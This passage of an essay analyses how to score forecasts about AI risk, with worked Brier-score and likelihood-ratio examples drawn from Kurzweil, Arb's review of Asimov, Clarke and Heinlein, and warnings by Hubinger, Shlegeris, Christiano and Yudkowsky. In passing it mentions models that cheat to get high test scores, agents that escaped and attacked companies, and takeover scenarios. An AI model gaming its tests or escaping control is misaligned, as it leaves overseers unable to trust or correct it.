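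People who support the same cause can make different forecasts. Marcus and Tegmark both signed the March 2023 open letter, published by Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, calling on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They disagree about how soon AGI will come, and at most one of them can be right. The letter didn't commit them to a date, because signing it meant supporting a policy, and a person can support a pause whether they put the risk at 5% or 95%. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the proposal was too weak. A rule that counts signatories as "the warners" would therefore include Marcus, who says he is not a doomer, and leave out Yudkowsky, the best-known doomer.

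The people who argued under Garfinkel's post were at least as far apart, though all of them took AI risk seriously. Garfinkel put the probability of catastrophe in the single digits, Shah below 50%, Habryka above 50%, and Yudkowsky close to 100%. No single event could prove the whole group right or wrong.

Such a group can receive a joint score, but the result depends heavily on the method. Suppose four members put the chance of a major AI accident within five years at 5%, 20%, 50% and 95%, and no accident happens. Their Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.0025, 0.04, 0.25 and 0.9025.

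| Whose forecast stands for the group | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The most alarmed member | 95% | 0.90 |
| Each member, with the scores averaged | 5% to 95% | 0.30 |
| The average of the four forecasts | 42.5% | 0.18 |
| The median of the four forecasts | 35% | 0.12 |

A group's average forecast always scores at least as well as its members do on average, and the gap is exactly the variance of their forecasts. So a group whose members disagree widely looks much better when a judge scores its average forecast than when the judge scores each member separately. Either method is defensible if the judge also uses it for sceptics. It is not defensible to treat the most alarmed member's forecast as the group's, though newspapers and opponents often do this because that member is the most quotable.

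The choice of whose estimates to average can also reverse a trend. Garfinkel wrote that most researchers in the field now put less weight on Yudkowsky's original scenario than they did when they joined. Branwen answered that far more people take the danger seriously than in the 1990s, when Yudkowsky was nearly alone. Both can be true. Suppose one of 100 researchers gives doom a 90% chance and the other 99 give it zero. Years later, 29 of the 99 have raised their estimates to 20%. The average among researchers who give doom any chance has fallen from 90% to about 22%, while the average among all 100 has risen from 0.9% to 6.7%. A sceptic and a warner could use the same survey to report opposite trends.

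Saying that a fringe discredits everyone who warns about AI risk is the simplest case of judging a group by one member. If the protest group StopAI did make the extinction claim that people attribute to it, the claim belongs on StopAI's record, and on other warners' records only to the extent that they repeated it or agreed with it at the time. Warners can abuse this defence, though. Yudkowsky did more than almost anyone to develop and spread the idea of AI risk, so people who cite him as a founder to show the group's foresight can't dismiss him as a fringe figure when his views on nanotechnology come up.

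Warners, in turn, often treat sceptics as one group. Whenever a new model does something that one sceptic had called impossible, they count it as a defeat for "the sceptics". But sceptics disagree with each other. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport rejects the idea of superintelligence but calls the experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack reckless. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer argues that the best bet is that tomorrow will be more or less like today. Kaplan thinks that something like AGI may already be here. If AI transforms ordinary life within five years, deBoer will have been badly wrong, but Kaplan may not have been wrong at all. If AI agents do serious damage because companies were careless, Newport can claim that as a correct prediction.

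### Changed minds, second-hand quotations and borrowed credit

Even after a judge has decided who belongs to a group, some predictions are hard to assign.

When people change their minds, the record should keep both views with their dates. Say someone in 2015 gives an event a 60% chance of happening by 2025, lowers this to 10% in 2020, and the event doesn't happen. The first forecast scores 0.36 and the second 0.01. If each counts for the five years the person held it, the average is 0.185. Scoring only one forecast would ignore either the mistake or its correction. A change of mind after the outcome doesn't improve the score, but it can still be evidence about future judgement if the person explains what went wrong. Garfinkel gives the example of Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker where Matthews works, who was publicly dismissive of AI risk, came to take it seriously, and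 then wrote an analysis of why he had been dismissive. Pinker's admission that he underestimated language models deserves similar credit, within its limits.

Quotations should come from the original, with its qualifications, for friends as well as opponents. Garfinkel writes that Yudkowsky, when pressed by Hanson, suggested that economic output could plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. A footnote gives the actual exchange, in which Hanson raised the figure and Yudkowsky answered that it "doesn't sound right", except perhaps for the last stretch after an AI had nanotechnology. Garfinkel rightly thinks that the forecast was extreme in either version, but a critic who copied only the main text would be judging Yudkowsky by a number Hanson proposed. Habryka, defending Yudkowsky, reported that Christiano had said Hanson's predictions looked particularly bad.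 Christiano explained that he had meant Hanson's dates, and Habryka corrected his comment.

Probabilities are distorted even more when people repeat them. Shah gave Yudkowsky's estimate as 99.99%, a figure he had heard second-hand. Other people in the discussion thought that this was Yudkowsky's estimate "without miracles", and that his overall figure was nearer 95%. The odds differ by a factor of more than 500. Ngo added that some people state the probability their own reasoning leads to, while others first adjust it towards what their colleagues think. A judge who compares one person's unadjusted number with another's adjusted number will find the first person overconfident even if the two agree about everything. If nobody can find the original statement, or tell which kind of number it was, the entry should be listed as an attribution and not scored.

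Dates matter as much for assigning credit as for assigning blame. Branwen called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* Yudkowsky's work "with the serial numbers filed off". Another commenter then produced a mailing-list message from December 1998. In it, Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligent AI should choose its own morality, and Bostrom told him that an AI could be highly intelligent without any motivation to act morally. This is an early version of what is now called the orthogonality thesis, a central idea in the case for AI risk. A third commenter noted that the book's chapter on how fast an AI might improve itself uses terms and arguments from Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate. Each man therefore has a claim to part of the book, and settling which part requires going through it idea by idea.

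A group that claims a member's success has to show how many of its members made the same forecast at the time, because a large enough group will nearly always contain someone who turned out to be right. If three out of forty made the forecast, the group's record on that question is three out of forty, even if all forty now say they expected it. The group must also count the failed forecasts of everyone whose successes it claims, so people who warn about AI risk and take credit for Amodei's forecast about bigger networks have to count his failed forecasts too.

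## Marking vague and undated predictions

Even with a complete and correctly attributed list of predictions, someone has to decide which ones came true. When the predictions are vague, that person's choices can affect the result more than the forecaster's skill does.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the clearest case. Since 1990 he has published well over a hundred predictions about technology, many of them about AI. He is an enthusiast, but marking a warner's predictions raises the same problems. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him, wrote that 115 of 147 predictions had come true and 12 more were "essentially correct". That makes 86%, a figure others have repeated. Diamandis linked to a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions. Luu marked that list as it stood when Diamandis wrote, and found 4 of 59 right, or 7%.

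The two figures cover different predictions, which explains part of the gap between them. The 147 in Kurzweil's *How My Predictions Are Faring* are his predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The Wikipedia list has dates from 1985 to 2019, and most of its entries are for 2019.

Several people have to mark the same predictions to show how much a score depends on the marker. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each one on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group of volunteers rated them separately. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 statements for 2019. The ratings were 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% "cannot decide", 15% weakly false and 52% false, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*

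| Marker | Material | Right or nearly right | Wrong or nearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, later count | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Second volunteer group | The same statements | 30% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | 24% | 67% |
| Luu | 59 list entries, mostly for 2019 | 7% | 93% |

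One Kurzweil book yielded 108, 147 or 172 predictions for 2009, depending on who counted them. Both groups of volunteers scored him below 50%, far below his own figures. Armstrong still thought that 30% was much better than chance for claims this specific, but when a reader asked how anyone could calculate chance here, the reply was that it was a subjective impression. Other futurists may grade more generously. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, a professional forecaster called Kurzweil's count "essentially sound" and rated his own predictions 66% correct and 22% essentially correct.

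### Why the marks differ

In a 2005 talk Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, criticized this prediction in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. Taken literally, it was false. It was true if it meant only that phones and other small devices would take over much of what computers did, but people in the audience may already have had such devices in their pockets. A prediction earns no credit for a loose reading that was already true when the forecaster made it.

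Much of the difficulty in marking predictions comes from words like "common". Kurzweil predicted that people would commonly use translation software on phone calls by 2009, and defended this by pointing to apps that came out at the end of that year. He also said three-dimensional computer chips were common, though a market survey projected that even in 2015 they would have only about a quarter of the memory market and 6% of the rest. One reader who discussed Armstrong's results suspected that Kurzweil says "common" when he means "on sale".

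Predictions that join two claims with "and" are also hard to mark. According to Wikipedia's list, Kurzweil predicted that neural networks and genetic algorithms (programs that improve by imitating natural selection) would be in wide use in 2019. Luu marked this wrong because only neural networks were. Another reader thought it deserved credit because most people in 1999 would have dismissed the idea. That seems fair for Wikipedia's summary, but Kurzweil actually wrote that most of the world's computing would go to these two methods, which is a much bolder claim and almost certainly false for 2019.

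Splitting a prediction into parts can favour the forecaster. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use in 2009, mainly for long journeys, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second true. Kurzweil gets one out of two if the halves are counted separately, and zero out of one if they are counted together. A forecaster can also turn a single guess, such as that chips will keep improving, into a dozen predictions about laptops, supercomputers and so on, which will nearly all succeed or fail together.

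Hit rates also don't reflect how hard the predictions were. Luu found that Kurzweil's few successes were mostly dull, such as the prediction that there would be no global economic collapse by 2019. The economist Bryan Caplan has won all 23 of his settled bets, largely by betting against people's rash claims. His record shows good judgement about other people's claims, but it wouldn't help anyone foresee a big change before it was nearly certain.

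The result also depends on how the ratings are combined. The 12% "true" figure for 2019 is the share of all volunteer ratings that were "true". Luu pointed out that if each statement gets its average rating instead, only 3 of the 105 count as true. Averaging also cuts the plainly false share from 52% to 30%, because averages fall in the middle of the scale when markers disagree. Luu counts everything short of "true" as false, which does more than the averaging to make the result look so bad.

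### How Arb marked three science-fiction writers

People often ignore long-range forecasts about AI on the claim that such forecasts have always been bad. To respond to this, the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky paid a small firm, Arb Research, to check the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction, without first checking whether they had been right.

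Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of the three men's nonfiction. It extracted every prediction it could find and dropped those that had nothing to do with technology. It scored each remaining prediction for correctness, giving 2 if it was clearly right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was clearly wrong. It also rated difficulty from 1 to 5, where 1 meant that people generally knew it already, 3 that it was speculative but in line with existing trends, and 5 that there was no trend to go on. Most predictions had no date, so Arb gave them the average time span of the same author's dated ones. It published the spreadsheets and offered $5 for every cell that a critic persuaded it to change.

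One reader of *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) challenged Arb's marks for two of Heinlein's predictions. Arb had marked Heinlein right for forecasting that an electronic brain would control all aircraft across a continent, partly because autopilots exist. The reader thought this was a plain miss, and Arb agreed to change the mark to ambiguous. The reader also complained that Arb had marked Heinlein wrong for saying in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. But when he found his copy of the book, he saw that the sentence came in a discussion of hospitals for old people on the Moon. He conceded that this counted against his complaint, since Heinlein probably meant travel for the masses.

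About half of Asimov's predictions for thirty or more years ahead were right, as were about half of Clarke's and about 35% of Heinlein's. Karnofsky called the record as a whole "fine". He thought Heinlein was bad, Clarke solid and Asimov impressive. In 1964, Asimov had predicted that by 2014 people would read documents and books on their phone screens, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars.

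Luu marked a different set of people and called the record of futurists poor. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, most of whom were selling a vision of the future, and scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon at 10%. Several of the others were too vague to score. Luu also read every statement as written and dropped any that said only that something "may" happen. Karnofsky left near misses out of his percentages, while Luu would count them as misses. For a writer with 40 hits, 40 misses and 20 near misses, Karnofsky's method gives 50% and Luu's gives 40%.

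They disagree less than their verdicts suggest. Luu accepts that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would score well above the Wikipedia futurists even under stricter marking. The choice of marking standard can change the score of a single record by a similar amount. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions in 2004, and Luu gives him 4.5 out of 9 as written, or 7 to 8 if getting the direction right is enough.

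Karnofsky wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future, and half marks on hard questions suggest that they can. He argued that AI forecasters should do better, because they spend far more effort and state probabilities. Luu replied, more convincingly, that stating a probability doesn't help if someone guessed the number it depends on. In one of the reports Karnofsky relied on, the chance of transformative AI runs from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing becomes. Much of the argument about AI is also over when things will happen, and Arb's marks are little help in judging predictions of timing because Arb supplied most of the dates.

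Arb's work took about eight weeks, and language models could make it much faster. Spicer tried this in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, using two OpenAI models that are now long out of date. On one article by Asimov, the better model found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of those 10 the same mark as Arb. It generally marked more harshly than Arb. It found between 12 and 17 predictions from run to run, and the other model found between 6 and 17. Spicer adjusted his instructions to bring the marks closer to Arb's, so their agreement doesn't prove that either was right. Newer models will be more consistent, but Asimov's reputation could still influence their marks, and somebody still has to choose how strict they should be.

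### Statements that are not predictions

Many quotations used against AI warners, and some used against sceptics, aren't forecasts. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) proposed a scheme for sorting claims about AI before judging them. Armstrong and Sotala had already separated out conditional scenarios, plans for building an AI, and statements about obstacles or about the field as a whole. In the argument over risk, four other kinds of statement cause most of the confusion.

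A call for regulation isn't a prediction of disaster, because someone can want a rule to guard against a small chance of great harm. Suppose an audit costs $1 million and a disaster would cost $10 billion. The audit is worth having if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than one in 10,000, so a person who demands it may well expect nothing to go wrong. Similarly, a sceptic who says it is too early to regulate hasn't predicted that AI will be harmless.

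A computing-power threshold in a proposed rule is also not a prediction that models above it will do harm. In the think-tank proposal that people had offered as an example of crying wolf, the strict rules began at 10²³ training operations. Critics can fairly hold such a low limit against the think tank's judgement on policy. But if its staff had put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand for each such model, they would have expected twenty models in a row to be harmless with a probability of 98%. If they had written that models of this size *would* cause a disaster, that prediction would belong on their record.

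A thought experiment, such as the story of an AI that is ordered to make paperclips and turns the planet into them, shows how something could go wrong in principle. It is not a forecast. A story with dates, such as *AI 2027*, is harder to judge because some of its milestones were meant as forecasts.

The most common vague predictions are statements that something *could* happen, which are right if it happens and not wrong if it doesn't. Marking them as hits gives forecasters credit for claims that could not have failed, as when Arb gave full marks to a prediction that something "may well" happen. Marking them as failures when nothing happens is just as unfair. They belong in a separate column unless the speaker gave a probability. "AI will never do this" is different because a single counterexample refutes it, so sceptics who make such claims risk being wrong and should get credit for the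 claims that survive.

### Rules for marking

- Wording. Read the page around the sentence, as the Heinlein dispute shows. Decide whether joined claims count as one prediction or several, and do the same for everybody.

- Date. Use the date in the first version. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and he later changed this to "1970s and 1980s". In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, and by 2016 he expected it by 2029. The roboticist Rodney Brooks shows how to date a forecast properly. Brooks (2023), in *predictions scorecard 2023 january 01*, marks forecasts that he had labelled five years earlier as "by" a date, "no earlier than" a date, or "not in my lifetime", which he defined as after 2049. This lets a sceptic be wrong on a particular day. If a prediction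 has no date, the marker can call it right once it has happened, but otherwise has to leave it open.

- Threshold. Replace "common" or "widely used" with a number before looking up the facts. The 2019 volunteers disagreed most about whether students without a computer were "rarely an issue".

- Markers. Use several, hide the forecaster's name from them, and publish how far apart they were. On the five-point scale, the volunteers' ratings for 2019 had an average standard deviation of 0.97, where 0 would be complete agreement and 1.4 an even spread over all five ratings. They were unanimous on only five statements, all of them false.

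- An "unclear" category. Keep it separate from near misses, and report the result both with and without it. Kurzweil's 2019 record is 12% if only "true" counts and 34% if "weakly true" and "cannot decide" count as well. Anyone who wants to call it good has to explain why even the generous figure is only a third.

- Difficulty. Judge it by what other people expected at the time, since successes look obvious afterwards. One of Armstrong's readers suggested asking ordinary people which of a futurist's new predictions they agree with, and comparing the two records ten years later.

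- Data. Publish every mark. Armstrong and Sotala reported in 2012 that experts' predictions of when AI would arrive looked no different from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed with her.

Kurzweil made a vague prediction about AI in 1999. According to Wikipedia's summary, he predicted that by 2019 "virtual artists", meaning computers that could make their own art and music, would "emerge in all fields of the arts".

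A lenient marker takes Kurzweil's 1999 prediction for 2019 to mean that some programs can produce art of some kind. Programs could do that by 2019, so the marker counts it as a hit. But Kurzweil wrote a program in high school that composed music in the style of classical composers, and he appeared on television with it in 1965. On this reading, the prediction was already true 34 years before he made it, so its difficulty is 1.

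A strict marker would require programs that made original work in every major art form by the end of 2019. No program had come close in fiction or film by then, so the prediction was wrong. Luu also marked it wrong, calling it perhaps technically true but "not even close in spirit".

Someone who keeps the strict meaning but forgives a few years' delay would call the statement a near miss, with a difficulty of perhaps 4. Anyone can now get pictures, songs, stories and short films from an AI system, though it is debatable whether a program that works on request is making its own art. On Arb's scale, the three markers would give the statement 2, 0 and 1. The 1 is probably the fairest, with a note that Kurzweil's date was several years too early. A warning that comes true equally late should get the same mark and note.

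## Scoring probabilities and conditional claims

A numerical warning avoids most of the trouble with words like "may" and "common". But if someone gives a danger a 10% chance and it doesn't happen, we can't call the forecast simply right or wrong. We can only compare it with a rival forecast, using the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a warner gave a disaster a 10% chance and a sceptic gave it 1%. If nothing happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.99 to 0.90, or 1.1 in the sceptic's favour. If the warner had said 90%, it would have been 0.99 to 0.10, or about ten to one. The table shows the probability that a listener who started at 50% should give the warner's view when the sceptic's figure is 1%.

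| Warner's probability | After a quiet period | After the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 48% | 91% |
| 20% | 45% | 95% |
| 50% | 34% | 98% |
| 90% | 9% | 99% |

"It didn't happen, so the warning was wrong" is a good reply to someone who said 90% but a very poor one to someone who said 10%. If the event doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio favouring a sceptic over a warner who said p can't exceed 1/(1 − p), however confident the sceptic was. That limit is 10 for a forecast of 90% and 1.11 for a forecast of 10%.

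Scott Alexander made the same point on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, about warnings that sending Ukraine new weapons might provoke Russia to use a nuclear bomb. Suppose one theory gives each new weapon a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear attack and another gives it 0%. If Ukraine receives three new weapons and Russia doesn't use a nuclear bomb, someone who began with 50% on each theory should still put 48.5% on the first.

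He also tells a story about a drug. A friend warns against taking any, then against going above 100 mg, then 250 mg, then 500 mg, and each time the dose turns out to be safe. The takers stop listening, try 1,000 mg and die. His lesson, on Astral Codex Ten, is that "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" is not a failed prediction. He is right, but the safe doses are still some evidence against the friend's estimates. If she had put 30% on each of three doses being deadly, she would have given a 34% chance to all three being safe. Someone certain the three doses were safe would have given that outcome 100%, so the results favor that person by a ratio of nearly 3. Before the 1,000 mg dose, the evidence suggests she probably exaggerated the danger of each step, but nobody has tested her belief that some dose is lethal.

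### Hubinger's decade and Shlegeris's year

In early September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, this was his own view and not Anthropic's, and he later said the risk from current models was low.

The decade he meant ends in September 2036, but press reports soon gave earlier deadlines. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has "within the next decade" in its text but "this decade" in the summary at the top. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) moved the deadline to the next football World Cup and credited the forecast to a "whistleblower". That description fits Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic.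 Coxon had said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no percentage.

The slip matters for scoring. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while 10% over four years is 2.6% a year. If everyone is alive at the end of 2030, a forecaster who said "10% by 2030" will have given that outcome a 90% chance, while Hubinger will have given it about 96%, assuming an even spread. His actual figure is probably higher still, because he expects the danger to come from systems more capable than today's.

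If AI hasn't killed everyone by September 2036, a sceptic's 1% will beat Hubinger's forecast by a likelihood ratio of 1.1. A scorer can't count more than that against him, because "more than 10%" commits him only to the minimum. If he meant 40%, the ratio should be 1.65, but he would have to say so first. If AI does kill everyone, the ratio will be at least ten to one in his favour, but nobody will be alive to score it. This forecast will therefore never help or hurt his reputation much, and assessing his judgement requires looking at his other forecasts. Geoffrey Hinton's remark that the estimate was "not unreasonable" is even less useful for judging a track record, because it doesn't commit him to a number.

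Judging forecasts over much longer periods doesn't help. The Irish Times cites a study in which 89 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments) and other experts put the chance of extinction by AI this century at 0.38%. If someone else says 10% and humanity reaches 2100, the ratio between their implied probabilities of survival is only 1.11. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told the newspaper's readers that such estimates are "all over the place because we are clueless". The spread shows that many of the estimates must be far off, but a century without extinction would not show which.

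Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, made a forecast in November 2026 that is much easier to score. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a very real possibility (maybe 20%)" that within a year, problems with misaligned AI will "prevent you from going about life normally". He included death and enslavement, but also collateral damage, such as the release of bioweapons or the start of major wars. The forecast can be scored in November 2027, and in many of the cases he describes, people would still be alive to score it.

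The 20% row of the table shows how either outcome would affect the score. Before anyone can score the forecast, someone has to decide what counts. "You" could mean a programmer in San Francisco or a farmer in Kenya. A war that begins because one government fears another's AI may or may not be a misalignment problem, but his wording about damage "related to all this" suggests that he would include it. One workable rule would count the event as having happened if AI systems acting against their developers' wishes, or a conflict over such systems, stopped most people in some large country from working or travelling as usual for a month. This rule would exclude another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

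If Shlegeris repeated the forecast every November and every year was quiet, the ratio in favour of the 1% sceptic would grow from 1.24 after one year to 2.9 after five and 8.4 after ten. Multiplying the yearly ratios is valid because each new forecast already takes account of the years before it.

### "I only said 10%"

Some warners make the opposite mistake and assume that a 10% forecast can never be shown wrong. A single forecast reveals little, but a long series can show that the probabilities were too high. If someone makes 29 unrelated forecasts at 10%, the chance that none of the events happens is just under 5%. With 50 forecasts it is about 0.5%, and if none of the events happened, the record would favor a rival who gave each one 1% by more than 100 to 1. The forecasts don't have to be about extinction. A warner who puts 10% each on a particular cyberattack this year, a particular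 law passing and a particular laboratory accident is building a record that people can check, and should expect about one in ten such events to happen.

The forecasts have to be independent, though, or nearly so. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance to each of twenty events that all depend on whether AI very soon begins to speed up its own development. The forecaster thinks this speedup has a 20% chance of starting, and that each event has a 50% chance if it does and no chance if it doesn't. The chance that none of the twenty events happens is then 80%, rather than the 12% it would be if they were independent, so twenty misses would be about as informative as one.

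Something similar applies to the warnings of autumn 2026, several of which appear in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, said the intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, would happen in 2027 "after all". Paul Christiano saw "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very many people or the government would be overthrown. Ajeya Cotra said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

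These three views are linked. Kokotajlo and Christiano were responding to a report by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities. The report estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of help from AI. Cotra works at METR and is married to Christiano. Anthropic had blacked out the most important evidence in the report, so few outsiders could check it. If the estimate is wrong, all three will probably be wrong, and a critic should count that as one large shared miss, not three. If they turn out to be right, that should also count once. Mother Jones adds that the six-month warning is an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover, most of whom expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

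### Ranges and moving dates

Hinton predicted in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would arrive within 5 to 20 years, which means between 2028 and 2043. Taken literally, the forecast fails if such AI arrives before 2028, as Kokotajlo now expects, or still hasn't arrived in 2043. The forecast is only about capability, so it would be correct if AI smarter than humans arrived in 2035 and did no harm.

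A marker can learn something about Hinton's forecast before 2043. Hinton did not say how sure he was of the range, so this example assumes he meant 90%, with 5% on an earlier date and 5% on a later one. Spreading the 90% evenly over the fifteen years gives 6% a year. For comparison, an imaginary sceptic gives such AI only a 20% chance of arriving by 2043, spread over the same years.

| Still no such AI in | Hinton's probability of that | Sceptic's probability of that | Ratio in the sceptic's favour |
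|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 95% | 100% | 1.05 |
| 2033 | 65% | 93% | 1.4 |
| 2038 | 35% | 87% | 2.5 |
| 2043 | 5% | 80% | 16 |

Most of the evidence comes at the end of the range, and it depends heavily on the assumed 90%. If Hinton meant only that the date was as likely to fall inside the range as outside it, with 25% on each side, the ratio in 2043 would be about 3 instead of 16. A range without a probability is therefore harder to score than it looks. Scoring the forecast also requires a clear threshold for when AI counts as smarter than humans. Prakash Narayanan, an optimist about AI, says that it may already be smarter than any individual human. If so, the event Hinton forecast has already happened, earlier than his range predicted.

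Scott Alexander's range is easier to use because it consists of three yes-or-no forecasts, each with a date. In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. That leaves 25% for later than 2045 or never, so if there is no AGI by 2045, even a forecaster who was certain of that outcome would have given it only four times the probability he did.

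Many forecasters revise their predicted dates before those dates arrive. Eli Lifland works with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In November 2026, after the METR report, Lifland moved his median date for an AI that can take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to trends accelerating as much as they did. His earlier forecast therefore scores poorly for being too slow, and his new one gets no credit for an acceleration he had already seen.

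People can also move their dates the other way, year after year, so that the event is always close and no deadline ever passes. A scorer can handle this by converting each date to an annual chance. Someone whose median is always three years ahead is in effect giving the event a 21% chance every year. That implies a 10% chance of ten years passing without the event, compared with 82% for someone who always said 2% a year. Ten years without the event therefore favor the 2% forecast over the moving date by a factor of about 8.

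Revising an estimate in the same direction every year is not in itself a sign of bias. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people who reason well shouldn't be able to predict which way their own beliefs will move. A commenter on the essay gave an apparent counterexample, a person who thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing doom each year until 2050 and none after that. This person will very probably lower the estimate every year. With 25 years to go the total risk is 22.2%, and after a year without doom it is 21.4%. But there was also a 1% chance that the estimate would jump to 100%, and the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 22.2%, because the likely small decrease exactly offsets the unlikely large increase. Drift is a concern when it doesn't balance in this way, as when someone moves the date back every year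 and never lowers the risk.

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, an essay posted in mid-2025, compares talk about AI doom to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever without getting any higher. It proposes that if January 2028 feels "basically like it does today", people should stop and reconsider their focus on doom, and it asks for ways to make forecasts like *AI 2027* easier to prove wrong. One commenter replied that most people they knew who expected AGI fairly soon had 2032 to 2037 in mind, so 2028 was the wrong test for about 80% of the registered predictions.

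The reply is correct, since a deadline has to come from the forecasts it is meant to test. But some forecasts have changed since then. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues now say that an AI able to take over AI research will likely arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. January 2028 is now a fair date for testing their forecasts, provided that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much in the meantime. If these systems don't arrive by then, that would count less against Mowshowitz, who puts the chance of the first arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

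### When nobody has built it

Some warnings apply only if something else happens first, as in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book claims that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it. Until someone builds it, the forecast can't be scored as wrong because humanity is still here, or as right because of the alarm of 2026.

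*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviews the year after the book's publication. It lists the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model, and the OpenAI agents that got loose from May onwards and were attacking other companies by July. These events may support some of the reasons the book gives, but they can't count as hits for the claim in its title, because the condition in that claim hasn't been met.

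The claim can be proved wrong only if its supporters say beforehand what "it" is. If "it" meant any AI smarter than an individual human, and Narayanan is right that such AI may already exist, the claim may already have failed. Supporters also need to say when they expect "it". *The Problem*, published by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, a month before the book, comes close to giving a date. MIRI was unwilling to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

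Multiplying the two forecasts gives one that doesn't depend on a condition. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance to superhuman AI by 2045 and a 95% chance to everyone dying if it arrives. Assuming that death follows quickly, that person must give a 76% chance to everyone dying from it by about 2045. If nobody has built it by then, only the 80% forecast should be marked down, because the 95% forecast is still untested.

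Christiano's forecasts have conditions too. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about a coin flip if people build AI as fast as they can. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he also gives a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if there is no slowdown. A treaty that stopped development next spring would void the second forecast, but a two-week pause by one company presumably would not. Christiano should specify how much of a slowdown would void it before one happens, so that neither he nor his critics can choose the threshold afterwards.

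People can test the reasons behind a conditional claim before the claim itself can be tested. A review of the book in Lawfare, a site about law and national security, divides the argument into three open questions: how hard it is to align an AI with human intentions, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. The first question can yield forecasts about today's systems. Christiano says that current training methods produce models that cheat to get high scores, and that when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Someone who thinks alignment is an ordinary engineering problem should expect the cheating to fade as developers work on it.

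In an invented example, Christiano's side gives a 70% chance that the most capable models will still cheat on more than some agreed share of tests at the end of 2028, and the other side gives 20%. Cheating above that share would favour Christiano's side by 3.5 to 1, and cheating at or below it would favour the other side by about 2.7 to 1. Two people who disagree could write down real figures in an afternoon. The result would be evidence about how hard alignment is, but it wouldn't settle whether a cheating AI could defeat the human race, so it should shift the odds of the claim in the book's title by less than a factor of 3.5.

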